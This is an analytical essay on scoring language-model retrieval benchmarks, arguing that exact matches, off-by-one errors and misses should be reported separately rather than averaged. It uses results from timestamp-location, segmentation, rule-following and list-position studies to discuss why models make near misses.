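Partial credit would separate the two prompt layouts that tie under exact scoring because Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 150 exact answers with each. If an off-by-one error earns 0.75 and a miss earns nothing, the layout with 10 misses scores 91.7% and the one with 7 scores 92.9%. The gap comes from only three trials, though, and a score sensitive to small improvements is also sensitive to chance differences of the same size.

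### Different errors, same average

The main objection to a single score is that many mild errors and a few total ones can produce the same average. Suppose that two systems each locate 100 quotations, and that an answer one sentence off gets 0.75:

| System | Exact | One sentence off | Wrong part of the debate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 75 | 0 | 25 | 75% |

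System A is useless for the automated podcast because every clip would need recutting, while system B produces 75 finished clips. Someone searching the recording by hand would probably prefer system A, because it always leads to the right speech, while system B would lead to the wrong part of the debate a quarter of the time. The average score doesn't help either user choose between the systems.

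A defender of partial credit can reply that the evaluator should set the credit for near misses to suit the use. With no credit, as the podcast requires, system A scores 0% and system B scores 75%. With a credit of 0.95, which might suit the search tool, A scores 95% and B still scores 75%. This works for an evaluator with one use in mind, but a public leaderboard has readers with many uses, and its single credit value determines the ranking of A and B for all of them.

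Developers still need a single number when choosing among many versions of a method. Tian and colleagues, for example, compared 60 combinations of settings for one of their methods using a weighted sum of four measures, including WindowDiff and F1. A developer can examine the chosen version's errors afterwards, but readers who see only the published average cannot.

A low average doesn't always mean that a model counted badly. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 13.1% on the synthetic part of OOLONG, but Bertsch and colleagues examined 2,400 of its outputs with the help of another model and found that 60% contained no answer. They suspect that DeepSeek-R1 tried to label every item in the text before answering and reached its output limit. A larger limit might help with that, but it would do little for a model that finished its count and got it wrong.

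Tian and colleagues' method improved the average WindowDiff while finding fewer boundaries than an earlier method. Across five groups of documents, the main version lowered the average WindowDiff from 0.407 to 0.336, an improvement of 17.6%. On the same documents, F1 with a tolerance of one sentence fell from 0.287 to 0.129. In four of the five groups, the new method marked no boundaries in more than 80% of the documents. Tian and colleagues themselves warn that a better WindowDiff does not imply that the method finds boundaries reliably.

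Errors near the ends of a text add little to WindowDiff, which explains the most extreme result. In one set of 100 documents, a language model wrote about 5% of each text. Suppose such a document has a single change of author, 5% of its length from one end. The distance *k* is then a quarter of the document's length, so there are three-quarters as many pairs to check as sentences. The boundary separates only 0.05/0.75 of the pairs, or 6.7%, so a program that marks nothing would score 0.067. The new method scored 0.076 on this set, far better than the earlier method's 0.321, but it marked no boundary in 97 of the 100 documents.

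## The case for reporting the outcomes separately

The two systems that tied at 75% need different repairs. System A places every clip one sentence off, so it needs a check on where clips start and end. System B cuts three-quarters of its clips perfectly but takes the rest from the wrong part of the debate, so it needs a better search. The average doesn't show which repair a system needs. If an evaluator reports the numbers of exact matches, off-by-one errors and misses separately, the developer can see what to fix, and readers can still combine the counts into whatever score they prefer.

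### Splitting the exact-match rate in two

The three counts also allow a reader to divide the exact-match rate into two factors. The location rate is the share of all answers that land within one unit of the target, which is the same as McCammon's adjusted accuracy. The boundary rate is the share of those answers that are exact. If *E* answers are exact, *O* are off by one and *M* are misses, then

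*E*/(*E* + *O* + *M*) = (*E* + *O*)/(*E* + *O* + *M*) × *E*/(*E* + *O*)

exact rate = location rate × boundary rate

McCammon tried eight layouts with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weakest put each sentence after its timestamps and the query after the whole transcript, and it produced 70 exact answers, 66 off-by-one errors and 44 misses. The location rate is 136/180, or 75.6%, and the boundary rate is 70/136, or 51.5%. Their product is the exact rate, 38.9%.

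The two rates show how much each kind of repair could achieve. If the developer corrected every boundary but left the search as it was, 75.6% of the answers would be exact, a gain of 36.7 percentage points. If the model always reached the right place but made boundary errors at the same rate as before, 51.5% would be exact, a gain of only 12.6 points.

Another layout, which put each sentence between its start and end times, had nearly the same location rate. It produced 99 exact answers, 38 off-by-one errors and 43 misses, so the model located 76.1% of the passages and got 72.3% of those exactly right. Its exact rate was 16 points higher than the weakest layout's, almost entirely because the model made fewer boundary errors. With this layout, fixing the boundaries or the search would raise the exact rate by similar amounts, 21.1 and 17.3 points respectively.

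This reading assumes that an off-by-one answer means the model found the place, which the counts alone can't establish. If none of the 66 off-by-one answers in the weakest layout came from finding the passage, the true location rate would be 38.9% and the boundary rate 100%, and the developer should work on the search. The estimates of each repair's value also assume that the two rates are independent, but passages that the model finds only with a better search may have boundaries that are harder to get right than those of the passages it already finds.

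### Shifted boundaries and missing boundaries

Fournier and Inkpen separated near misses from full misses in text segmentation. Their metric, segmentation similarity, counts the edits that would turn one set of boundaries into another. A transposition moves a boundary to the neighbouring position and represents a near miss. A substitution adds or removes a boundary and represents a full miss. By default each edit costs one point, and the score is

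similarity = (possible boundary positions − cost of edits) / possible boundary positions

A text of 20 sentences has 19 possible positions. If the topic changes after sentence 10, the scores are:

| Program's boundary | Transpositions | Substitutions | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| After 12 | 0 | 2 | 0.89 |

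A program that places the boundary one sentence late gets the same score as one that misses the change of topic. This scoring is still more lenient than counting the late boundary as two errors, a false boundary and a missing one, but only the edit counts distinguish the two programs. An evaluator could separate the scores by penalizing transpositions less, but would then have to decide how much less.

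Fournier and Inkpen recommend checking the number of edits of each type to see whether the tolerance for near misses is too generous or too harsh. They merged the edits into one score partly because raw edit counts are hard to compare between texts. Four edits are a lot in a text with 13 possible boundaries but few in a text with 1,000. That is a good reason to divide by the number of possible boundaries, but an evaluator could do this separately for each type of edit and publish both shares.

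### Losing the place and breaking a rule

An evaluator who sees only two timestamps has to infer whether the model found the passage. When a model copies out a whole text, the words around an error give more direct evidence of where the model was in the text. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to copy a text of random words while applying a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. Each word with a rule scored 1 if the right replacement appeared in the right place and 0 otherwise. By this measure, the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct.

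The scoring program compared each line of the answer with the same-numbered line of the correct text. This works only while the two stay aligned. For example, if the model copies the first four lines of a seven-line text, repeats lines 2 to 4, and then finishes with lines 5 to 7, the program compares the repeated lines with lines 5 to 7 of the correct text. It marks the replacements in lines 5 to 7 wrong, even though the model made them correctly three lines later.

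In a follow-up study, Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, matched lines by their content and measured three things separately. Synchronization, *P*, is the share of positions at which the answer and the correct text correspond, with every skipped or extra word counting against it. Rule execution, *H*, is the share of correct replacements among words that have a rule and have kept their place. The misfire rate, *F*, is the share of the remaining matched words to which the model wrongly applied some rule. If *π* is the share of words that have a rule, then

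share of correct positions = *P* × [*πH* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *F*)]

The first factor resembles the location rate, and the bracket resembles the boundary rate. For GPT-4o mini, *P* was 66.8%, *H* was 94.6% and *F* was 0.66%, and about 9.7% of the matched words had a rule. The formula then gives 66.1% of positions correct. If the model had never lost its place, with the other rates unchanged, the result would have been 98.9%.

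Kutomanov used these figures to reinterpret the first study, concluding that at most 16% of its failures could be wrong replacements by a model that had kept its place. In the rest, either the model had lost its place or the program had been unable to match the lines. The number of rules had no detectable effect on whether GPT-4o mini kept its place, but longer texts made it lose its place more often. A developer who took the old score as a measure of rule-following might therefore have shortened the list of rules instead of the text.

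The averages depend heavily on the test's design. Kutomanov deliberately included loads so heavy that every answer failed at some settings. Requests at those settings made up 32% of the total but 80% of the failures of synchronization and rule execution, so the 66.1% figure does not indicate performance in ordinary use.

The old score also did not cover words without a rule. Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed the published answers whose lines had all kept their length, and found that the model had often changed such words. In 66% of the answers where it did so, it made every replacement the rules required correctly, so those answers got a perfect old score.

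The errors can also move in opposite directions. In Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrong replacements became less likely and misfires more likely as the share of words with a rule rose. In a merged score, these changes would partly cancel out.

### Missing content and contradicted content

Wrong answers can differ in kind even when distance from the right answer has no meaning. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) presents GAMUT, a test from Meta with 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each question has a checklist of about 15 items that a complete answer should contain. A language model judges whether the answer meets, partially meets, misses or contradicts each item.

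With a pass-or-fail verdict, an answer that omits a dish's main ingredient would score the same as one that names the wrong ingredient. Chen and colleagues object that this treats "a cautious answer and a confidently wrong one alike". They publish the share of each verdict, along with a single score in which a partially met item earns half a point and a contradiction costs two points. The score also gives more weight to important items. The results for GPT-4o and for Qwen3-VL 235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show why the shares are useful:

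| Model | Met | Partially met | Missing | Contradicted | GAMUT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.7% | 12.6% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 39.4% | 12.1% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 33.0% |

The scores are almost equal, but Qwen3-VL met about ten percentage points more of the items than GPT-4o and contradicted more than twice as many. The order of the two models depends on the penalty. If contradictions were penalized no more than omissions and all items had equal weight, Qwen3-VL would score 45.5% and GPT-4o 36.0%. Someone who needs a thorough first draft and will check every fact might prefer Qwen3-VL, while someone who can't check might prefer GPT-4o. With the shares published, both can choose without accepting the two-point penalty.

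### Why totals do not show which answers moved

Separate counts can still mislead an evaluator who compares them before and after a change, because different changes to individual items can produce the same totals. If off-by-one errors fall by 20 and exact answers rise by 20, then 20 off-by-one errors may have become exact, or 20 misses may have become exact while 20 off-by-one errors became misses. To find out which happened, the evaluator has to follow individual items.

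Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextGuard*, did this for a method of revising answers. The model drafts an answer, lists what seems right and what seems wrong or missing, and then revises the draft with instructions to leave alone the parts that seemed right. The method was tested on CL-Bench, 1,899 tasks that require a model to apply information from a long text. The tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements each, and an answer solves a task only if it meets all of them. A near miss here is an answer that fails only a few requirements, wherever they occur.

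After ContextGuard, the number of tasks solved by Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, rose from 183 to 263. Tasks with exactly one failed requirement fell from 243 to 205, and those with two or three rose from 567 to 584. The table groups tasks by how many requirements the original answer failed and shows how many then moved to another group. The last column gives each group's size after ContextGuard.

| Failed requirements | Tasks before | Moved to fewer failures | Stayed in the group | Moved to more failures | Tasks after |
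|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 183 | not possible | 123 | 60 | 263 |
| 1 | 243 | 68 | 77 | 98 | 205 |
| 2–3 | 567 | 144 | 301 | 122 | 584 |
| 4–8 | 700 | 187 | 472 | 41 | 666 |
| More than 8 | 206 | 67 | 139 | not possible | 181 |
| All tasks | 1,899 | 466 | 1,112 | 321 | 1,899 |

Of the 243 tasks with one failed requirement, the model solved 68 but did worse on 98. The group with two or three failures grew by only 17 tasks, although 266 tasks left it and 283 entered. Overall, 466 tasks moved to a group with fewer failures and 321 to a group with more. The net gain of 80 solved tasks is the 140 newly solved tasks minus the 60 that only the original answer had solved.

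These details help explain why the method works. When Jin and colleagues removed the instruction to protect the parts that seemed right, the model newly solved 108 tasks but spoiled 88, for a net gain of only 20. The full method solved 60 more tasks than this version, 32 through additional repairs and 28 by doing less damage. The totals alone would show only the difference of 60.

Some of the movement between groups may not come from revision. ContextGuard starts by writing a new draft, with a reminder of the instructions, so a task can change groups before any editing. Noise in the judging may also contribute, because a language model judged the answers and its repeated verdicts on the same requirement agreed 88% of the time. Jin and colleagues used the majority of three verdicts, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

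McCammon claims, without publishing such a table, that 90% of the off-by-one errors in the weakest layout became exact matches in the best one. The best layout produced 164 exact matches, 9 off-by-one errors and 7 misses. Since only 16 of its answers were not exact, at least 50 of the weakest layout's 66 off-by-one errors, or 76%, must have become exact. The totals therefore support part of the claim, but the true share could be anywhere from 76% to 100%.

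This calculation is informative only because the best layout left so few errors. JSON with the query last produced 94 exact answers, 51 off-by-one errors and 35 misses. The layout that put each sentence between its timestamps produced 99 exact answers. Given these totals, any number of the 51 off-by-one errors, from none to all, could have become exact answers in that layout. McCammon generally reused the same passages across layouts, so a table could show how outcomes changed from one layout to another. It would have to track passages instead of single trials, because the first try at a passage in one layout doesn't correspond to the first try in another.

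### Where to draw the line

The evaluator chooses the cutoff between an off-by-one error and a miss, and moving it changes both rates even though the answers stay the same. If 10 of the 44 misses in the weakest layout were two sentences off, and the evaluator accepted that distance, the location rate would rise from 75.6% to 81.1% and the boundary rate would fall from 51.5% to 47.9%, while their product would stay at 38.9%.

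The other methods involve similar choices. Fournier and Inkpen let the evaluator decide how far a boundary can move before it counts as a full miss. Kutomanov matches two lines only if more than half the words of the shorter one coincide, and asks whether a probability could replace this fixed threshold. For timestamps, a simple remedy is to publish how many answers fell at each distance from the target. Readers could then choose the cutoff that suits their use.

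### Ranking with three numbers

A leaderboard ranks systems, but three separate counts do not always determine a ranking. They do when one system has more exact answers and fewer misses than another, because it then scores higher whatever credit between 0 and 1 an off-by-one answer earns. The best layout has both advantages over the weakest.

In other cases the order depends on the credit. With a credit of *c* for each off-by-one answer, JSON with the query last scores 94 + 51*c* points, and the layout with sentences between their timestamps scores 99 + 38*c*. The totals are equal when *c* is 5/13, or about 0.38, and JSON is ahead when *c* is higher. A reader can work this out from the counts, but can't tell from them which value of *c* is right. A leaderboard can still rank by a single score and print the counts next to it, as Chen and colleagues do with their verdicts.

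### What a miss can contain

Even after the evaluator separates out the off-by-one errors, the misses still include several kinds of failure that need different remedies. A model may respond that it can't find the passage, return times that appear nowhere in the transcript, or choose a different passage with similar wording. A model that too readily responds that it can't find the passage may need a different instruction, while one that returns nonexistent times needs a program to check them against the transcript. A model that chooses a similar passage, as with the wrong budget figure in the factual control question, needs a way to compare the candidates.

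McCammon does not divide the misses this way but ran a test relevant to one of the distinctions. The queries quoted passages from the House session of 12 June 2025, but the context contained the previous day's transcript. McCammon instructed the models in the prompt to return zero for both times if the passage was absent. Any other answer was a false positive, because it gave a location for a passage that was not there.

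The test used only the best layout, with six passages of each length and three tries at each, which makes 18 trials per length for each model. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had no false positives. The Gemini models had none on passages of one to three sentences but some on longer ones:

| Model | 5 sentences | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 16.7% |
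| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.6% | 22.2% |

McCammon found this pattern surprising, since a long passage should be easier to tell apart from anything in another transcript. But the samples are small. The highest rate, 22.2%, is 4 trials out of 18, and two difficult passages could account for all four. Each GPT-5 model's perfect record covers 30 passages, so it doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of several percent.

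A low false-positive rate also means little unless the model can find passages that are present, since a model that always returned zeros would have no false positives. Flash-Lite had none on single sentences, but when the passages were in the transcript, at least half of its answers in the same layout were misses, counting all five lengths together. If many of those misses were zeros, the model was rejecting passages whether or not they were there. If they were real times from elsewhere in the debate, it could recognize an absent passage but confused passages that were present. McCammon does not report how many of the misses were zeros, although a program could count them from the saved answers.

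## Does an off-by-one answer show that the model found the right place?

The location rate counts every off-by-one answer as a sign that the model found the passage. Whether that is reasonable depends first on how likely a random guess is to land next to the target. This almost never happens in a transcript of 2,772 sentences, but it happens about a third of the time in a list of five items.

### How often a guess lands next to the target

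Suppose that a text has *N* places, and that the target and the model's guess are each equally likely to be in any of them. There are *N*² possible combinations of target and guess. The text has *N* − 1 pairs of neighbours, and each pair can occur in two ways, with either the target or the guess coming first. Therefore

chance of an off-by-one answer = 2(*N* − 1)/*N*²

| Places | Exact | Off by one | Further away | Off-by-one share of wrong guesses |
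|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 32% | 48% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 72% | 20% |
| 20 | 5% | 9.5% | 85.5% | 10% |
| 2,772 | 0.04% | 0.07% | 99.9% | 0.07% |

The last column equals 2/*N*. In a five-item list, two in five wrong guesses are near misses, so a near miss is almost no evidence of whether the model found the item.

In the transcript, random guesses would be off by one too rarely to matter. With the weakest of McCammon's layouts, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 110 wrong answers, and 66 of them were off by one. If all 110 had been random guesses, the expected number of off-by-one answers would have been 110 × 2/2,772, or about 0.08. This assumes that the model takes the passage's length from the quotation and guesses only where it starts. If it guessed the start and end separately, and an answer counted when either was off by one, the expected number would still be about 0.16.

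Models don't guess uniformly. One might often return the opening of the session, for example. But favoring one place can't explain the 66 near misses, because McCammon spread the passages across the whole transcript, so very few of them are next to any one place.

The model might find the right speech and then guess within it, which is harder to rule out. Neighbouring sentences usually have the same speaker and subject, and often share words, so a rough match could bring the answer close to the target sentence without identifying it.

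The number of misses limits how many off-by-one errors could come from random guessing. A model guessing at random among *W* sentences that include the target should produce (*W* − 2)/2 misses for each off-by-one error. That is nine in a 20-sentence speech, 1.5 in a group of five sentences and one in a group of four. The weakest layout had 44 misses and 66 off-by-one errors, a ratio of 0.67. Even if every miss fell within the right speech, the model must typically have narrowed its choice to fewer than four sentences. The estimate is rough because it assumes evenly spread guesses and the 180 trials use only 60 passages.

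An off-by-one answer is weaker evidence that the model found the right place when another method has already narrowed the search. In McCammon's two-stage method, a string search picks out about 20 sentences before the model reads anything. If those sentences form a single snippet, a ten-sentence passage can start at only 11 places in it, and a random guess would be off by one 16.5% of the time. The answer would be close to the target mainly because the string search had worked.

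### Near misses in short lists

*The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which a wrong answer is almost bound to be a near miss. In one, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the letters X, V, Z, Y and asked for the second-to-last. The model got it wrong 27% of the time. The right answer is Z, and two of the three wrong letters, V and Y, are next to it.

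The other example is a piece of Python code with two branches. The model was wrong most of the time when asked for the second-to-last branch, which is also the first. Because the only other branch is next to it, a model that always returned one of the two branches would have an adjusted accuracy of 100%, even if it never chose the right one.

Zhang and colleagues' main tests use lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words. A forward query counts from the start of the list, as in "What item is at the 3rd position from the beginning?", and a backward query counts from the end. Some queries give a position and ask for the item, while others give an item and ask for its position. A further set of queries counts from another item in the list. Each prompt includes three solved examples that show the answer format and whether counting starts at 0 or 1.

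Zhang and colleagues score answers by exact match, but they also plot them in confusion maps, which show how far each answer is from the correct position. A confusion map is a grid with a row for each position the query could ask about and a column for each position the model could answer. Darker cells mark more frequent answers. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and off-by-one errors lie directly beside it.

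For Qwen3.5-4B and lists of ten letters, the answers in the forward map lie roughly along the diagonal, with some errors around it, so the answer moves when the target moves. The answers in the backward map form vertical stripes because the model returns the same few positions regardless of the target.

Some answers in a stripe fall next to the target by accident. Suppose a model always returns the fifth of ten letters. If each letter is the target equally often, the model is exactly right 10% of the time and off by one 20% of the time, when the target is the fourth or sixth letter. Its adjusted accuracy is 30%, although the query has no effect on its answer. Uniform guessing would give 28%.

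An off-by-one rate of 20% could therefore come from a model that tracks the target imperfectly or from one that ignores the query. The evaluator can tell which by using the map or, more simply, by moving the target and checking whether the answer moves with it. Zhang and colleagues don't count answers by distance, so we don't know what share of Qwen's backward near misses were accidental.

One possible cause of the backward errors is that the model doesn't know how long the list is. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking how many items each list contained. Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly 96% of the time, the 2-billion-parameter version 78% and the 9-billion-parameter version 100%. Not knowing the length therefore can't be the main reason for the 4B model's backward errors.

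Zhang and colleagues speculate that the model numbers each item in order as it reads. The last number would give the length of the list, and the numbers would also help with forward queries. A backward query would require a subtraction, and the model may use less reliable shortcuts instead. The researchers did not examine the model's internal states to test this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, on lists of 20 letters. They report that backward retrieval was substantially less accurate than forward retrieval in commercial models as well as open ones. The larger GPT models scored close to 100% on forward queries from the start of a list.

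Zhang and colleagues' queries require the model to work out a position in a sequence, whereas a TimeStampEval query gives the wording of the passage, and the model only has to copy the numbers beside it. Trouble with counting backward therefore doesn't predict timestamp errors.

### A positional signal that spreads to neighbours

Since chance can't account for the near misses in a long transcript, something must be drawing wrong answers towards the target. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a process inside several open models that could do this. They studied how a model answers a question such as "What does Ann love?" after reading a list of people and the things they love. The model has to retrieve the item that the list links to Ann, and it uses three kinds of internal signal to do so:

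- The positional signal carries the place of Ann's entry in the list, such as second.
- The lexical signal carries the word "Ann", which leads to whatever the list links to that name.
- The reflexive signal is a pointer to the answer word itself.

In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with interchange interventions, in which the experimenter runs a model on two prompts and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other. They copied the state at the last token of the prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

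In their example, the original prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other prompt lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. Copying the state from the second run into the first makes each signal lead to a different answer:

| Signal that determines the answer | What it carries | Answer from the original list |
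|---|---|---|
| Positional | second entry | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |
| None of the copied signals | – | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the experiment on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did two of the ten retrieval tasks, and two models did all ten. With 20 entries in the list, the positional signal dominated near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B.

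Some of the remaining answers matched none of the three signals. These answers became less common with distance from the place that the positional signal indicated, so the positional signal blurs towards neighbouring entries in the middle of a list. The blur grew as the list got longer, which may be why earlier researchers, who used lists of two or three entries, could explain the answers by position alone.

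Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a simple formula to predict the model's preferences among the entries:

score of entry *i* = positional curve at *i* + lexical bonus if *i* is the lexical entry + reflexive bonus if *i* is the reflexive entry

The positional curve is a bell curve centred on the indicated place, so neighbouring entries also receive some of its score. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end. The lexical and reflexive bonuses each go to a single entry.

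They compared the formula's predictions with Gemma 2 2B's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The full formula scored 0.95 on average. Replacing the bell curve with a bonus for one entry lowered the score to about 0.85, so allowing for spread to neighbours improved the predictions. A formula with only a one-entry positional bonus scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all entries as equally likely.

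A blurred positional signal can still lead to the right answer. The interventions set the signals against each other, which an ordinary prompt does not do. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with either the lexical or the reflexive signal, the model consistently gave the answer that both signals indicated. When they made the lexical or the reflexive signal refer to a word missing from the list, the model relied on position, and its answers scattered around the indicated place. Near misses should therefore appear mainly when the lexical and reflexive signals are weak.

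Long contexts may weaken these signals. In another experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the entries, up to 500 tokens at a time. As the filler grew to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical signal lost influence, and answers at or near the indicated place became slightly more common. The positional signal also became less precise, and in the first half of the list almost no positional information remained except for the first entry.

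Something similar could happen with timestamps. The model would normally find the right sentence from the quotation's wording. If that signal weakened over 120,000 tokens, a blurred positional signal might lead the model to the sentence before or after. This would also fit Hsieh and colleagues' remark that Yi often returned values from near the target.

No one has shown that this process causes the timestamp errors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of at most 20 entries and answers such as "jam", whereas the transcript has thousands of sentences and the answers are long numbers. They could also read and change the internal states of their models, which outside researchers can't do with GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5.

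### Insensitivity to small shifts

Near misses may also come from the way many language models represent word order. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, rotates parts of each token's internal representation by angles that depend on the token's position. Some parts rotate quickly and differ clearly between adjacent tokens, but others rotate so slowly that moving by one token barely changes them.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) measures how this affects attention, the process that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token. The paper defines attention as positionally insensitive when shifting a token by one place changes its attention score by less than a chosen threshold. Fast-rotating parts reduce this insensitivity, but their fluctuations can reverse the ranking of a relevant word and an irrelevant one. Across 49 task settings, retrieval tasks were mainly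 vulnerable to insensitivity and reasoning tasks to reversed rankings.

This makes confusion between neighbours plausible, but on a much smaller scale than in TimeStampEval. Wu and colleagues' theory concerns adjacent tokens and single attention heads, which each calculate one set of attention scores. A sentence in McCammon's transcript averages about 44 tokens, including its timestamps. An answer one sentence off is therefore usually off by dozens of tokens, and insensitivity to a one-token shift doesn't explain that by itself.

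### Finding the sentence but copying the wrong number

A model can recognize an item and still report the wrong place for it. In one test in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a model must copy a long run of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single different word, such as "apples", somewhere in it. Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, separately recorded the cases in which the different word appeared in the copy but at the wrong position. In those cases the model had registered the different word but misplaced it. Chroma doesn't report how far the word had moved.

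With timestamps, the corresponding failure would be to find the right sentence and copy a number that belongs to its neighbour. The D.C. example shows how easily this could happen. In AssemblyAI's JSON, each sentence has a record that gives the start time, the end time and then the text. Around the first sentence of the passage, the contents come in this order:

1. 7,544,330, the correct start time
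2. 7,558,090, the end time of the first sentence
3. the text of the first sentence
4. 7,558,890, the start time of the second sentence
5. 7,577,080, the end time of the second sentence
6. the text of the second sentence

The correct start time comes before the text, but the model returned 7,558,890, the first number after the text. The model may have found the right sentence and then copied the next start time instead of the previous one.

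A blurred positional signal could produce the same answer, so one example can't decide between the two explanations. Off-by-one errors are less common when each sentence comes before its timestamps, but this finding can't decide between them either. In that layout, the correct numbers directly follow the sentence, which should reduce copying errors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' account also gives a reason to expect a difference. These models read from left to right, so when a number comes before its sentence, the model's representation of that number can't contain information about the sentence's wording. The model then can't use the lexical route and has to rely more on the others.

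The best fix depends on the cause of the error. If the model finds the right sentence but copies the wrong number, a developer could have it return the sentence and let a program look up the time. If the model confuses neighbouring sentences, that lookup would also return the wrong time, and shortening the context would be a better fix.

### Tests that would separate the two explanations

The simplest test would be to count how many boundaries were early and how many were late, which McCammon doesn't report. If models tend to copy the next record's numbers, starts and ends in JSON should be late much more often than early. When the text comes before the timestamps, the nearest wrong numbers belong to the previous sentence, so copying errors should more often be early. A symmetrical blur, like the bell curve in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula, would produce similar numbers of early and late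 errors in both layouts. A real blur might be lopsided, so the strongest evidence of copying would be errors that change direction when the layout changes.

A more direct test would ask for the sentence as well as the time. It would work with McCammon's altered quotations but not with verbatim ones, which the model could copy from the query. In one altered quotation, the query says "Public Broadcasting Service" where the transcript says "PBS". The tester could ask for the transcript's exact wording of the first sentence along with its start time. If the model wrote "PBS" but gave the next sentence's time, it must have read the right sentence and copied the wrong number. If it returned both the words and the time of the next sentence, it had chosen the wrong sentence. Asking for the wording might itself reduce errors, so the tester should also run the same passages without that request.

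McCammon's control with short contexts is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it. The six models received verbatim quotations and only a short stretch of transcript around each passage. Each model was tested three times on each of three passages per length, for a total of 270 trials. Five models made no errors. GPT-5 nano made three, one on a five-sentence passage and two on ten-sentence passages.

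Neighbouring records were as close together in the short contexts as in the full transcript. If models copied from the wrong record at a fixed rate, off-by-one errors should have been as common in the short contexts. But McCammon used only the layout with the text before the timestamps. In that layout, about 2.4% of answers were off by one even with the full transcript, so 270 trials would produce six or seven off-by-one errors at the same rate. There were three errors of any kind, and the difference is too small to show much, especially as the trials repeat the same 15 passages.

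The same control would be more informative in JSON with the query last, where about 13.6% of answers were off by one with the full transcript. At that rate, 270 trials would produce about 37 off-by-one errors. Finding most of them in the short contexts too would favour the copying explanation. If they almost disappeared, confusion between sentences would become more likely, although a long context might also make a model worse at copying.

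Adding filler between the records would provide another check. Filler moves the neighbouring record's numbers further from the target sentence, so copying errors should become rarer if they depend on closeness. Confusion between sentences should remain at least as common, because filler widened the positional blur in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists. The tester would need to remove an equal amount of text elsewhere to keep the total length the same.

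Researchers could also apply interchange interventions to an open model that makes off-by-one errors on transcripts. They would copy in the internal state from a prompt where the same quotation appeared at a different place. If the answers then clustered around that other place, including the sentences on either side, this would be direct evidence that a blurred positional signal affects timestamps too.

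## How off-by-one errors change with model size, prompt layout and reasoning

McCammon describes the off-by-one error as a stage between missing a passage and finding it exactly. When the transcript is in JSON and the query comes after it, small models mostly miss, medium-sized models are off by one on many of the passages the small models miss, and the largest models find those passages exactly. If McCammon's description is right, an evaluator could judge from a model's errors how close it is to solving the task, even when its exact-match rate is low.

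### The claimed progression

The six models belong to two families, and McCammon sees a different pattern of improvement in each. OpenAI's models improve in steps, with the off-by-one error as a "temporary holding stage". Google's models improve more gradually. Flash-Lite, the smallest, has a very high off-by-one rate, and exact answers replace some of those errors in Flash and more of them in Pro.

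The table shows the share of each model's answers that were exact, across all five passage lengths and with reasoning on. Some of McCammon's tables swap the labels for the two query positions, but the prose and the averages show which results belong to each position.

| Model | JSON, query after | JSON, query before | Sentence before its timestamps, query before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.2% | 22.8% | 44.4% |
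| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.6% | 90.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 62.2% | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.4% | 82.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| All six | 64.0% | 76.5% | 84.4% |

When the query comes after the transcript, the exact rate rises with model size in both families. Off-by-one errors are also most common in this layout, at 13.6% of all six models' answers, compared with about 7% in JSON with the query first and 2.4% in the layout in the last column.

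For JSON, the paper's text gives a separate off-by-one rate only for Flash-Lite, between 20% and 35% depending on passage length. The label on this figure is ambiguous, but it probably refers to prompts that place the query last, which the preceding sentence discusses. Since 7% of Flash-Lite's answers were exact, between 58% and 73% were misses. If McCammon's claim that GPT-5 reaches an adjusted accuracy of essentially 100% holds here, nearly all of GPT-5's 13 wrong answers were off by one, a rate of about 7%.

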